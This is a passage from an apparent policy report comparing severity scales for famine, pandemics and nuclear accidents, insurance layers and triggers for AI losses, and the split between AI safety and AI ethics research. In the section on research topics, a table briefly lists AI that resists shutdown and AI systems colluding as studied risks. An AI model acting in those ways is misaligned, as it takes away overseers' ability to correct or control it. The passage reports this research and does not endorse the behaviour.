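The average can be wrong. Analysts may know that an indicator is misleading in a particular place, or that food aid is already on its way. Leaving out any one indicator didn't change the result. The researchers could test whether expected aid explained it only in Afghanistan, and they couldn't rule that out there.

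The undercount was larger where the indicators disagreed. Baylis, in UC Santa Barbara's *Global measure underestimates the severity of food insecurity*, suggests that the groups worry about accusations of exaggeration and so "when in doubt, they undercount". This would explain why the incentive to attract aid doesn't lead them to overcount. An analyst may lose credibility by raising a false alarm but probably won't hear about it after missing some hungry people.

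Removing the 20% line, however, would leave most of the undercount in place. By the researchers' rough calculation, only 6.5% of the uncounted people were in areas near the line, and the rest were missed because of general caution across the scale. The researchers also found no undercounting in Phase 4 and above, where the guidance is more straightforward, so clearer criteria might help more than fewer tiers.

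At the top of the scale, the avoidance is more deliberate. *An elaborate global system exists to prevent famine. It's failing* (Masri, Nelson and colleagues, Reuters, 2024) reported that governments and rebels obstruct the IPC's work to avoid famine declarations. A famine embarrasses whoever controls the area, and they can often prevent a declaration by keeping out the people who would measure malnutrition and deaths.

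### A second level of health emergency

For years the World Health Organization (WHO) had a single level of alarm. Under the International Health Regulations, which now cover 196 countries, its director-general either declared a "public health emergency of international concern" or did not. A declaration lets WHO recommend measures to governments, which can ignore them. It does not release a fixed sum of money.

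An all-or-nothing alarm can make officials hesitate. When WHO's advisers first met about the new coronavirus in January 2020, they split over whether to declare an emergency. Some thought it was too early for a step with no milder alternative. WHO declared the emergency a week later. Several governments have since proposed an intermediate alert for events that deserve attention but fall short of an international emergency. Such an alert might have let WHO raise some alarm earlier, but it might also have delayed the full declaration if a divided committee had settled on the milder label as a compromise.

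In the amendments that countries adopted in June 2024, negotiators left out the intermediate alert and added a higher level, the pandemic emergency. *New Definition of Pandemic Emergency*, from Rau's IAS, lists four criteria: a communicable disease spreads widely across countries, overloads health systems, causes significant social and economic disruption, and requires rapid international action. The legal text also covers a disease at high risk of doing these things. Every pandemic emergency is also an international emergency, the level that already existed.

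The amendments took effect in most countries on September 19, 2025. They give WHO no new powers, according to the South Centre (2025), an organization of developing countries, though they should help governments cooperate on access to vaccines, treatments and tests. The German Federal Ministry of Health's *Amendments to the International Health Regulations (IHR)* describes the new financial mechanism as a way to use funds more efficiently to build up countries' core capacities. This helps countries prepare for future outbreaks but does not pay them when WHO declares a pandemic emergency.

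The tier is barely a year old, so there is no useful record of funding before and after its use. Even a good record wouldn't show whether middle tiers help, because this tier is at the top. A regional outbreak that falls just short of an international emergency gets no more formal recognition than it would have before the tier was added.

### Seven levels of nuclear accident

The International Nuclear Event Scale (INES) has five tiers between an anomaly (level 1) and a major accident (level 7). Levels 2 and 3 are an incident and a serious incident, levels 4 and 5 are accidents with local and wider consequences, and level 6 is a serious accident. Scientific American's *Nuclear Mishap or Meltdown?* explains that officials rate an event by its effects outside the site, its effects inside the site and how far the plant's layers of safety protection failed.

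INES is mainly a communication tool. The IAEA, the UN's nuclear agency, compared it to the Richter scale for earthquakes (IAEA, 2008). More than 60 countries had agreed to report events and their ratings to the agency, most of them within 48 hours, according to Live Science's *Nuclear Event Rating Scale Revamped*. A higher rating does not release aid or require an evacuation. At Fukushima, the most important decision was to evacuate the area within 20 kilometers of the plant, which Japan ordered on the second day of the accident in March 2011. Japan did not raise the rating from level 5 to level 7 until about a month after the accident, according to Atomic Insights' *As Fukushima gets moved from 5 to 7*.

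Fukushima and Chernobyl are the only two events at level 7, although Chernobyl was clearly worse. They share it because there is no level 8. Smythe, in *Nuclear accidents*, proposed a continuous scale in 2011 to fix this. It converts the radioactive material released into the air to an equivalent amount of iodine-131, to allow for the fact that some substances are more dangerous than others, and takes the logarithm. Each whole step up means ten times as much material, and there is no maximum. Chernobyl has a magnitude of 8.0 and Fukushima 7.5, so the ratio between their releases is:

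10^(8.0 − 7.5) ≈ 3.2

The scale also shows a gap that is not visible on INES. Among 33 accidents with good enough data, Smythe found four with magnitudes of 7.3 or more and none between 5.2 and 7.3, a difference of more than a hundredfold. This might mean that an accident becomes a runaway disaster once it passes a certain size. *Of disasters and dragon kings*, a larger statistical study, also found a distinct group of runaway disasters in both radiation released and dollar cost.

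But a precise number can still be wrong, or measure the wrong thing. Smythe gives the 1979 Three Mile Island accident a magnitude of 7.9, above Fukushima, while it is level 5 on INES. He says magnitude needn't match the harm to health, and accuses the American authorities of suppressing evidence of how severe the accident was. The ranking affects his forecast of a catastrophic accident every 12 to 15 years. Without Three Mile Island, his list has three such accidents in about 60 years, or one every 20 years.

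Smythe's scale separates the worst accidents from one another better than INES does, provided the release estimates are sound. It would hardly change the response to them, because governments have to order evacuations before anyone knows how much material has escaped.

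## How do insurers divide losses into tiers, and where do AI losses fall?

Insurers divide the cost of an event into layers, and contracts signed beforehand determine who pays for each layer. An alarm scale instead puts the whole event into one tier.

The owner of a damaged property pays first, up to an amount called the deductible. The owner's policy, known as primary cover, pays next, up to its limit. The insurer usually buys its own insurance, called reinsurance, which covers the insurer's losses above an attachment point, up to a limit. For a few kinds of disaster, the state provides a backstop by paying part of the cost of very large losses.

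### Following $1 billion through the layers

American terrorism insurance has one of the clearest backstops. After September 11, 2001, insurers rushed to exclude terrorism from their policies, and major construction projects stopped because lenders required cover that was no longer available (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, 2026). Congress responded by creating a federal program to provide the backstop.

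Under the U.S. *Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002*, as amended, each insurer has a deductible equal to 20% of the premiums it earned the year before on the relevant commercial policies. The government pays 80% of the insurer's losses above that. It pays nothing unless the whole industry's losses from certified attacks exceed $200 million in a year, and it stops paying when those losses reach $100 billion.

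Suppose a terrorist attack does $1 billion of damage to an office complex, just enough to reach the bottom of the mid-scale band. The owner has a deductible of $50 million and a policy that pays up to $900 million above it. The insurer earned $2 billion in premiums last year, so its federal deductible is $400 million. It has also bought reinsurance for its losses between $200 million and $400 million. The federal payment is:

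0.80 × ($900 million − 0.20 × $2,000 million) = $400 million

| Who pays | For what | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | The $50 million deductible and the $50 million above the policy limit | $100 million |
| Insurer | Its first $200 million, plus 20% of its losses above $400 million | $300 million |
| Reinsurer | The insurer's losses between $200 million and $400 million | $200 million |
| Federal government | 80% of the insurer's losses above $400 million | $400 million |

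In practice, several insurers would probably share such a large policy, and even a large loss reaches the upper layers only if it is concentrated among few insurers. If ten insurers of the same size split the policy equally, each loses $90 million, which is too little to reach its federal deductible or its reinsurance. The government and the reinsurers then pay nothing, even though the damage is still $1 billion and the industry's losses are still far above the $200 million trigger.

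### Three triggers that missed

A trigger is the measured condition that releases a payment. Besides its $200 million trigger, the terrorism program requires the Treasury secretary to certify that the attack was terrorism. Under the Act, the secretary cannot certify an attack that cost property and casualty insurers $5 million or less.

In April 2013, two bombs at the Boston Marathon killed three people and injured more than 260. President Obama called the bombing an act of terrorism, as the risk-modeling company AIR Worldwide points out, but the Treasury never certified it as one. Insured losses stayed below the Act's $5 million threshold, according to Insurance Journal's *A Look Back at Boston Marathon Bombing Insurance Claims* (2023). Treasury & Risk's *What Is Terrorism* (2014) reports $2.5 million for property claims and $23 million for health care. It attributes both to property and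 casualty insurers, but their losses would then have far exceeded the threshold, so health insurers, whose payments the Act does not count, probably paid most of the $23 million. An attack that injures many people but damages few buildings can therefore miss the threshold even if the medical bills are several times higher than $5 million.

Certification wouldn't have brought in federal money, because the losses were far below the program's trigger. It could even have hurt businesses that had declined terrorism cover, because standard policies generally exclude terrorism and insurers could then have denied their claims. The bigger problem was that the Treasury did not say whether it was reviewing the attack. Most of the insurers interviewed by GAO, Congress's auditor, said similar silence in future could leave them unsure whether to pay claims.

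The program has never had to pay a claim, according to the Office of Rep. Mike Flood's *House Passes Congressman Flood’s Terrorism Risk Insurance Reauthorization Bill* (2026). In June 2026 the House voted 373 to 15 to extend it through 2034. Real Estate Roundtable's *House Passes Seven-Year TRIA Reauthorization* (2026) reports that the bill would also raise the certification threshold to $10 million starting in 2029, which would exclude more attacks like the one in Boston.

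The World Bank's pandemic facility had a more damaging gap. It relied partly on catastrophe bonds, whose investors earn high interest but lose some or all of their money if a specified disaster happens. According to a Reuters report by Strohecker, $95 million in bonds and $55 million in insurance covered Ebola and some other diseases. A death toll of 250 would release $45 million, but only if there were enough confirmed cases or deaths in more than one country.

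The Ebola epidemic that began in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 2018 had killed more than 2,200 people by 2020, nearly nine times the first death threshold. The bonds and insurance paid nothing because almost all the deaths were in that country. The facility's separate cash window did contribute to the response.

Money is especially useful against Ebola before it crosses a border, but this condition withheld the money until containment had failed. Artemis, a news service on catastrophe bonds, defended the design, saying the facility had to deal with all possible pandemic threats and one trigger had to work for diseases as different as flu and Ebola. That reasonably describes what investors had agreed to cover.

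The rules for COVID-19 had a similar problem. They required at least 250 deaths in countries eligible to borrow from the World Bank, at least 20 deaths in each of two or more countries, and a wait of at least 12 weeks from the start of the outbreak, according to a World Bank fact sheet (2020). If cases doubled every week, an outbreak would grow about 4,000-fold in those 12 weeks.

Jamaica's catastrophe bond was parametric, meaning that it paid according to physical measurements, here a hurricane's path and the air pressure at its center, rather than deaths or damage. Lower pressure generally means a stronger storm. When Hurricane Beryl hit in 2024, the prime minister declared the island a disaster area, but the pressure did not fall far enough and the bond paid nothing, according to Insurance Journal's *Jamaica Catastrophe Bond Headed for Full Payout After Hurricane, World Bank Says* (2025).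 Hurricane Melissa met the conditions in October 2025, and on November 7 the World Bank (2025) announced that Jamaica would receive the full $150 million.

Insurers call the mismatch during Beryl basis risk, meaning that the measurement a contract uses can diverge from the buyer's loss. In return for accepting this risk, the buyer gets paid quickly, without waiting for adjusters to inspect thousands of ruined houses. Jamaica limits its basis risk by not relying on the bond alone. The World Bank's *Third Catastrophe Bond for Jamaica* (2026) lists its other protections as budget reserves, credit arranged in advance and a regional insurance pool. After Melissa, the pool paid $70.8 million for the cyclone and $21.1 million for heavy rain, according to the World Bank's *Jamaica Preparedness Delivers After Devastating Hurricane* (2025). The bond's payout brought the total to about $242 million.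 In May, the World Bank (2026) priced a replacement bond that provides $200 million of cover.

It isn't obvious what the trigger for an AI catastrophe bond would measure. An outage at a model provider can be measured in hours, but there is no comparable measure for a model that gives wrong answers while appearing to work normally. Trout and colleagues say that AI agents often fail this way. Even for epidemics, there are no established standards for building triggers, according to *Designing Trigger Mechanisms for Epidemic and Pandemic Financing and Response*.

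### What insurers mean by a catastrophe

In insurance, a catastrophe is an unlikely event that costs roughly hundreds of millions of dollars or more. Trout and colleagues estimate that private insurers could cover catastrophes up to the low tens of billions, though with some strain. They call anything beyond that "societal-scale", and warn that people in AI policy often use "catastrophic" for this higher level. Insurers therefore recognize a middle tier between ordinary claims and losses that only governments can cover, and the lower part of the mid-scale band falls inside it.

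Insurers can set car premiums from past accidents, but the disasters in this tier are so rare that they leave too few claims to learn from. Catastrophe modelers instead estimate how likely different disasters are and what they would cost. They often report the 1-in-250-year loss, the amount that a year's losses have a 0.4% chance of exceeding. An insurer that wants to survive such a year needs enough capital or reinsurance to pay for it.

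Correlation between customers' losses can greatly increase that amount. Suppose an insurer has 10,000 customers, and each has a 1% chance of losing $1 million this year. The expected loss is $100 million whether or not the losses are connected. If they are independent, the 1-in-250-year loss is just under $130 million, because good and bad luck mostly cancel out. If the customers instead all depend on one system that has a 1% chance of failing, and its failure would cost each of them $1 million, the 1-in-250-year loss is $10 billion, so the insurer needs nearly 80 times as much money for the same expected loss.

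The insurance industry says its main fear about AI is a single mistake that causes many losses. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon said that insurers can't afford a mistake by an AI provider that "ends up as 1,000 or 10,000 losses". *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a 2026 paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, quotes the remark and concludes that no insurer has yet priced this risk credibly.

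The industry's definition also counts only losses that insurers might have to pay. An AI failure that killed 5,000 uninsured people would not count as a catastrophe if nobody could be sued over it, and insurers would have no reason to model it or hold capital for it. Trout and colleagues say that insurers have no interest in diffuse harms to society because people can't sue over them.

### New exclusions and small policies

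Most insurance for AI losses is unintentional. Policies from before the AI boom neither include nor exclude AI, so they may cover it, which insurers call silent cover. As of March 2026, Trout and colleagues put more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents in this category. Trout has a conflict of interest, as an employee of the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells explicit AI cover. Rosanes explains in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* that much of the silent exposure is in cyber, general liability and technology policies.

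Insurers are gaining ways to remove the silent cover. Verisk, whose ISO unit writes standard policy wording for American insurers, issued three optional exclusions for generative AI, effective January 2026. Under the broadest, a business's general liability policy no longer covers bodily injury, property damage, or personal and advertising injury arising from generative AI. Verisk defines generative AI as a machine-learning system that can create "content or responses", according to Big "I"'s *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. A hospital's dosing software might well fit that definition.

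The insurer W.R. Berkley introduced an even wider exclusion in 2025 for policies that cover company directors and professional mistakes. It applies to "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a defendant could lose coverage just because a plaintiff alleges that AI was used.

More than 60 insurance groups have asked US state regulators to approve AI exclusions, and regulators have granted over 80% of the requests, according to CSIS. But not every insurer with approval plans to use it. AIG, for example, says it has no plans to do so. A lawyer in Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) expects insurers to adopt some form of exclusion quickly, but thinks some will hold back to keep their policies attractive, or will charge extra for AI risks.

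For mid-scale harm, the most important part of Verisk's wording is the exclusion of bodily injury and property damage. CSIS reproduces an October 2025 table that sets 14 AI risks against eight kinds of business insurance. Insurers excluded 90 of the 112 combinations. Injury and physical damage from defective AI were still insurable under product and general liability policies, but Verisk's forms would remove that cover.

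The law professors Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey think the worry that AI losses may be uninsurable is exaggerated. They point out that existing policies pay some AI claims, and they expect a separate AI insurance market to grow, as one did for cyberattacks. There are signs of such a market. Munich Re pays if an AI system performs worse than an agreed standard, the insurer CFC added explicit AI cover to seven product lines in June 2026, and AIUC insures companies whose AI agents pass its tests.

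The policies are small, though. Armilla, another specialist, offers up to $25 million per customer and AIUC up to $50 million. AIUC's largest policy would therefore cover at most 5% of a $1 billion loss. AI developers aren't much better covered. OpenAI reportedly has up to $300 million in coverage for emerging AI risks, and Anthropic agreed to pay a $1.5 billion copyright settlement from its own funds. Mid-scale AI losses thus fall mostly on the companies involved, or on the victims if those companies can't pay.

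### When one failure hits many customers

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* estimates that three providers of AI models (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google) account for over 80% of business deployments. Regulation Tomorrow's *Silent AI risks finally make some noise* (2026) describes the result as unmodeled risk concentrated around a few companies but affecting a broad range of clients. The danger is reduced because each provider runs several families of models that fail in different ways, and most application developers keep a backup from another provider. Backups are a good defense against an outage but don't help much against an undetected error, because nobody knows to switch.

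How much a reinsurer pays can depend on whether its contract counts related losses as one event or several. Suppose one insurer covers all 400 hospitals in the earlier example of the faulty dosing model. It pays $2 million for each death, or $800 million in total, and has the same reinsurance as in the terrorism example. If the reinsurance contract treats the deaths as one event, the reinsurer pays $200 million. If it treats them as 400 separate events, each loss is far below the attachment point and the reinsurer pays nothing. Trout and colleagues want policies to state in advance what links a set of losses.

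They also recommend that, for now, insurers exclude losses caused by failures at AI model providers, because the industry cannot yet insure them. This would protect insurers in the 10,000-customer case but leave the customers to bear the losses. The customers can't recover much from the provider either. OpenAI's standard business terms limit its liability to what the customer paid in the previous 12 months, and CSIS says other providers offer comparable terms.

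Ordinary software has already caused a loss of this kind. On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but staff had to repair many of the computers by hand, and Delta Air Lines canceled about 7,000 flights over the next few days. CSIS cites the outage as an example of what could happen if a widely used AI model had a defect.

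Insurers spread their risks by covering customers in many countries and industries, but many of those customers lost their computers on the same day. The defect was in security software, not an AI model, so the incident isn't evidence about how often models fail. But it shows that one supplier's mistake can cause losses at thousands of unrelated businesses, even if the supplier corrects it within hours.

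### Copying nuclear liability

The most developed proposal for covering larger AI losses is modeled on nuclear power insurance. American utilities largely refused to build reactors without affordable insurance, and private insurers would not cover a major accident alone. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 eventually led to three layers of coverage. Private insurers cover about the first $500 million, the nuclear industry collectively pays about the next $13 billion, and the government is responsible for anything above that.

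*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes similar rules for developers of the most advanced AI models. Liability for a catastrophic event would be strict, so victims would not have to prove carelessness. It would also be exclusive, so victims could sue the developer but no one else in the supply chain. The developer's liability would be capped, and developers would have to carry insurance to cover it.

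One objection to capping liability is moral hazard, the tendency to take more risk when someone else will bear the loss. A developer liable for at most $50 billion has less reason to prevent an accident that costs $100 billion.

Trout replies that liability already has a cap, since a company can't pay more than it has. Without insurance, a developer with $20 billion in assets can lose at most $20 billion in the $100 billion accident, and the victims go without the rest. With a $50 billion cap and compulsory insurance, the victims receive $50 billion, and the developer pays premiums before any accident that reflect the $50 billion liability. Insurers also have a reason to inspect the developer and charge it less if it is careful.

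This reply works if the cap is well above what developers could pay on their own and if the insurance exists. The second condition looks hard to meet. OpenAI's reported $300 million of cover is less than 1% of $50 billion, and even a mature private market would struggle to provide cover in the low tens of billions. Trout and colleagues suggest that AI developers form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. Each developer would then have a financial interest in the others' safety, as nuclear operators do.

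A government layer creates another form of moral hazard. Trout and colleagues call the terrorism program a straight subsidy and cite evidence that it encouraged risk-taking. They prefer the nuclear model, in which public money is used only after industry money runs out. They would also have the government demand safety measures or premiums in exchange for its coverage. CSIS favors the same order of layers but would wait for better data on AI losses before setting the amounts.

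The nuclear record supports part of this case. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) finds that insurers appear to have priced the nuclear risk they bear successfully, reactor by reactor. But it adds that policy limits protect them from truly catastrophic losses, so their success is weak evidence that anyone can price the top layers. Cyber insurance is a less encouraging precedent. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff concluded in a 2025 study that cyber insurers competed on price and breadth of cover and did little to improve their customers' security.

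AI also differs from nuclear power in ways that make the layers harder to apply. A nuclear accident happens at one reactor, and the roughly one hundred commercial reactors in the United States are all in known places and under one regulator. A faulty model could cause losses at thousands of businesses with no common regulator. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) predicts disputes over what counts as an "AI incident" and how much cover incidents of different severity should have. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) still describes nuclear energy as the closest parallel among the industries it examines, though it acknowledges that the sources and likelihood of AI catastrophes are less clear.

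The nuclear layers would cover only the lower end of the mid-scale band. If courts awarded $5 million for each death, their $13.5 billion would compensate the families of 2,700 people.

### War

None of these arrangements would cover much military harm, because insurance policies commonly exclude acts of war. Under the terrorism program, the Treasury can't certify an act as terrorism if it is part of a war declared by Congress, except for workers' compensation claims. The program also covers almost no losses outside the United States.

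It can be unclear whether a war exclusion applies to a cyberattack. The drug company Merck and its insurers fought over about $1.4 billion in cover after NotPetya, a 2017 attack that the insurers considered an act of war. Merck won in the lower courts, and the parties settled in January 2024, the day before New Jersey's Supreme Court was due to hear the case.

A mistaken missile strike is a much clearer case. The families of people killed abroad by an AI-assisted targeting error would probably have no insurance policy that covered the deaths. The armed force responsible would have no insurer to inspect its software or raise its premiums afterwards.

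## Does the split between AI safety and AI ethics neglect mass-casualty harms?

If no insurer examines an armed force's software, researchers might. But accidents that kill hundreds or thousands of people are not a typical subject for either AI safety or AI ethics, so both fields may neglect them. There is good evidence that the fields are separate, but much weaker evidence that the separation causes neglect of mid-scale harm.

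### How separate the fields are

Roytburg and Miller measured the split by looking at who writes papers with whom. They started with 102,329 papers from 12 AI conferences between 2020 and 2025, and kept 6,442 that were mainly about AI safety or AI ethics. Each paper then got a score:

score = safety keywords ÷ (safety keywords + ethics keywords)

A paper counts as pure safety only if it scores 1, and as pure ethics only if it scores 0. A paper that matches three safety keywords and one ethics keyword scores 0.75 and counts as mixed. Only 609 papers (9.5%) were mixed.

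They scored authors in the same way and linked those who had co-written papers, leaving out anyone with only one paper. In this network, 83.1% of collaborations were between authors in the same field.

That figure probably overstates the split, because 51% of the authors in the network were mixed. Roytburg and Miller also report that 73.5% of safety authors' collaborations were with other safety authors, and 68.2% of ethics authors' collaborations were with other ethics authors. For every 100 links between the fields, those rates imply about 277 links within safety and 214 within ethics, so 491 of 591 links, or 83.1%, are within a single field. The figures fit without any mixed authors, so the calculation seems either to leave them out or to assign each of them to one field. If it leaves them out, it excludes the half of the network most likely to connect the two fields.

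Roytburg and Miller's abstract also says that 5% of papers account for more than 85% of the connections between the fields. Their detailed results count authors instead of papers, and the best-connected 5% of authors lie on 88.1% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics authors. But when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the top 5% still lay on 86.4% of the paths. So nearly all of this concentration comes from a few people having many co-authors, which would be true with or without a split.

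A better measure of separation is how often a short chain of co-authors connects two people. Chains of up to five links connected 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs, compared with 21.5% when the safety and ethics labels were assigned at random. They connected 23.6% of pairs of safety authors but only 15.0% of pairs of ethics authors. The split is real, but AI ethics is also loosely connected internally, and an ethics author was slightly more likely to have a short chain to a safety author than to another ethics author.

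Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh studied how AI safety and AI ethics papers engage with each other's field. Their ethics papers came from the two main AI ethics conferences, and their safety papers from an existing collection, 35 organizations and some individual researchers. A language model scored each paper on how directly it engaged with the other field and how far it combined the two fields' concerns. Of all the papers, 95.4% scored low on both measures and only 59 scored high on both. Three quarters of the ethics papers and 60% of the safety papers never mentioned the other field.

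Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh call the low-scoring group "disengagement" and describe it as a deliberate refusal to engage, which is harsher than the scores justify. A technical paper about errors in training data has little reason to discuss AI ethics. The scores are also uncertain. When the researchers rated a sample themselves, their ratings agreed only moderately with the model's. Agreement improved after they read the model's reasoning and revised some of their ratings.

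They also found that the fields share more than concerns about opaque systems and weak governance. Researchers in both study why benchmarks are unreliable, what happens when real-world data differ from training data and, increasingly, how people misuse AI. The two studies are compatible, since researchers in the two fields mostly work apart but study some of the same subjects.

### Papers that belong to neither field

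Neither study can directly show whether there is a gap between the fields, because both start from papers that belong to one or the other.

Roytburg and Miller included a paper only if it matched at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords. A paper on errors in automated target recognition that used none of these keywords would not appear in their data. The safety list includes "AI weaponization" and "AI arms race", and the ethics list includes "meaningful human control", a common phrase in debates about autonomous weapons. But the only areas of application on the ethics list are health care, criminal justice, employment and education.

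In a test on 225 hand-sorted papers, the keywords caught 91% of the safety papers and 80% of the ethics papers. They also matched many irrelevant papers, so Roytburg and Miller then used a language model to keep only papers whose main topic was AI safety or AI ethics. This cut the collection from 11,831 papers to 6,442, but it could not recover papers that the keywords had missed. It also removed papers that merely apply AI to another domain, which could exclude some engineering work on weapons, hospitals or power grids. If the final collection contained few papers on mid-scale accidents, that could mean that few exist or that the filters had removed them.

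### The medium term is not the middle of the scale

Attempts to reconcile the two fields go back to at least 2018, but most describe a divide over timing. Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, called the two sides "presentists" and "futurists" and proposed reconciling them through their shared interest in AI. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh's *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (2019) argues against treating immediate problems such as privacy and bias as disconnected from later ones such as broadly superhuman AI.

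In *Bridging the gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) borrowed a legal idea, the "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people agree on what to do without agreeing on why. For example, someone worried about accidental war and someone worried about rogue AI could both support keeping AI out of the nuclear chain of command. Stix and Maas regard such agreements as a stopgap for urgent problems and warn that a sloppy one, such as "AI developers should ensure responsible AI development", may not reflect agreement on any particular policy.

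A harm's timing is a poor guide to its severity. An error in AI-assisted targeting could kill 150 people this year, and an AI system built in 2050 could cause a minor injustice. So even strong evidence that researchers neglect the medium term would not show that they neglect mid-scale harm.

Parson, Re and colleagues (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence in Strategic Context*, came closer to addressing severity. They thought "mid-term" effects, in which AI transforms societies while remaining mostly under human control, received much less attention than either current harms or superintelligence. But this category is about how widely and deeply AI changes society, and many such changes would not kill anyone.

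Baum's *Medium-Term Artificial Intelligence and Society* (2020) defines near-term AI as systems that exist or have a clear path to being built, and long-term AI as systems with at least human-level general intelligence. Baum suggests there might be a "dead zone" between them, too uncertain to interest people focused on near-term AI and too insignificant to interest people focused on long-term AI. One could make the same argument about severity, since an accident that kills 10,000 people is more speculative than biased hiring software and far less severe than extinction. But Baum offers the dead zone only as a possibility and did not survey either group. The paper also notes that people who care about a subject such as armed conflict may stay interested in it as the technology changes, which is a reason to doubt that the dead zone exists.

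The clearest separation of timing from severity is by Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*. They replace the near/long-term distinction with four questions:

- How advanced is the AI system?
- How far in the future are its effects?
- How certain are they?
- How extreme are they?

Each answer is a matter of degree, and only the last concerns severity. Prunkl and Whittlestone suggest that dividing the field in two may have led researchers to neglect effects between the immediate and the very long term, which is also about timing. But their framework also supports attention to mid-scale harm. They see a tension between working on extreme effects and working on effects that are certain, and think some research could address fairly high stakes while staying grounded in current AI. Fatal accidents involving systems already in use would fit that description well.

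The terms "near-term" and "long-term" are also outdated. Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, proposes dropping them because many leading experts think AI could become powerful enough to threaten human control within the decade. If so, the two fields are concerned with roughly the same years, and the severity of the harms they study becomes a more important difference between them.

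### Does talk of extinction crowd out other harms?

Some AI researchers think the problem is that AI risks compete for attention. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a statement calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues replied in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* that governments can pass only so many laws a year and academics can't study every risk. They argued that making extinction a priority would therefore take attention away from more pressing problems, including mass surveillance, disinformation and the military misuse of AI.

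Their argument applies directly to mid-scale harm. They think flawed AI, far short of superintelligence, could accidentally kill many people, potentially millions, for example if it were part of an autonomous nuclear strike system. They consider such an accident more likely with a flawed system than with a superintelligent one. But they also say that much AI research already tries to fix flawed systems, so they don't claim that no one is working on mid-scale harm.

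Häggström points out that whether attention to one field reduces attention to the other depends on whether the total is fixed. Suppose AI safety gets 40 units of attention and AI ethics gets 60. If safety rises to 70 and the total stays at 100, ethics falls to 30. But if the publicity around safety makes people more interested in AI's effects generally and the total rises to 150, ethics rises to 80.

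Häggström, whose own work is mostly on the safety side, describes two early tests. Grunewald (2023) looked at several measures of attention and resources for AI ethics after two widely publicized open letters on AI risk in spring 2023. Ethics appeared to gain substantially during the rest of the year. But GPT-4 also came out that spring and could have raised interest in both fields even without the letters.

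Friedrich (2023) avoided this problem by running an experiment. People who first encountered AI safety concerns then showed more support for addressing AI ethics problems, which is the opposite of crowding out. However, participants in a study can support both causes without giving up either, whereas a foundation that funds one project may have to turn down another. Häggström considers neither test conclusive.

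The two results make a strong version of the distraction argument less plausible, but they concern the problems studied in AI ethics. People could become more worried about both bias and extinction without thinking about an accident that kills 5,000 people.

### What researchers study

The most specific charge of neglect concerns war. *“AI Ethics” Discourse Ignores Its Deadliest Use*, an opinion essay in Current Affairs by an AI researcher, accuses the field of making "essentially no mention" of military AI. The essay uses "AI ethics" broadly, to include work on keeping AI systems obedient to people. It argues that even discussions of "bad actors" focus on individuals who might use chatbots to make bioweapons and leave out the US Department of Defense.

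Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh count papers, which the essay doesn't do. They listed 116 specific risks, 60 from AI ethics and 56 from AI safety, and tagged each paper with up to three. The list doesn't include the military use of AI, autonomous weapons or targeting errors. The table shows how often some of the tags appear.

| Risk | Field whose list includes it | Papers tagged |
|---|---|---|
| Bias in automated decisions | Ethics | 843 |
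| Gaps in liability and accountability | Ethics | 161 |
| Robots and other physical systems in real-world use | Safety | 154 |
| More effective or new kinds of cyberattack | Safety | 40 |
| AI that repeatedly improves itself | Safety | 37 |
| AI that resists being shut down | Safety | 34 |
| Design of biological, chemical or nuclear weapons | Safety | 21 |
| Political destabilization and AI-assisted coups | Safety | 20 |

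The table is also good evidence that AI safety researchers do not generally neglect mid-scale harms. For example, a cyberattack on hospitals or the release of a dangerous germ could kill thousands or millions of people without ending humanity's prospects. Cyberattacks come up about as often as self-improving AI, one of the classic ways humans could lose control of AI.

Still, the tags for cyberattacks, weapon design and coups together cover only 81 papers at most, about 2% of the collection. The tags are also rough, because one author assigned them from titles and abstracts and nobody checked them independently. The collection may include military papers even though it has no military tag. For example, a paper about who is responsible for a mistaken strike might be tagged for accountability gaps.

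People concerned with AI ethics do discuss war, but much of the work on military AI probably lies outside the collection because lawyers and arms-control specialists often publish elsewhere. Prunkl and Whittlestone list autonomous weapons as a typical near-term concern and cite legal scholarship from well before the current AI boom. Asaro wrote about banning such weapons in the *International Review of the Red Cross* in 2012, and Anderson and Waxman argued in 2013 that a ban would not work. According to *Medium-Term Artificial Intelligence and Society*, a major question in these debates is whether the weapons can tell enemy combatants from civilians. Google employees also protested the company's work on Project Maven, a military AI program.

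That work may still leave a gap, because research on banning autonomous weapons wouldn't necessarily help prevent errors by decision-support systems that propose targets for an officer to approve. Baum defines autonomous weapons as machines that use AI to select and fire upon targets. Decision-support systems don't fit this definition, even if the officer approves the targets after a few seconds.

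Another possible gap is failures that involve many systems at once, like the earlier example of one faulty dosing model at 400 hospitals. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh looked closely at the 163 papers that engaged with the other field, combined the two fields' concerns, or did both. Only six discussed how AI systems that seem safe individually can cause harm together through correlated failures, collusion or poor coordination, making this the rarest of 15 themes. Papers within a single field may cover it better, since 66 papers in the full collection are tagged for poor coordination among multiple AI systems, but that tag wouldn't cover a shared defect like the dosing model's.

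Policy documents seem to reflect the same division. Roytburg and Miller complain that major international reports on AI safety largely neglect bias and fairness, and that UNESCO's recommendations on AI ethics do not address long-term catastrophic risks. In both cases the missing subject is the other field's main one, so a report could cover both subjects and still have no section on military accidents.

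### Money and causes

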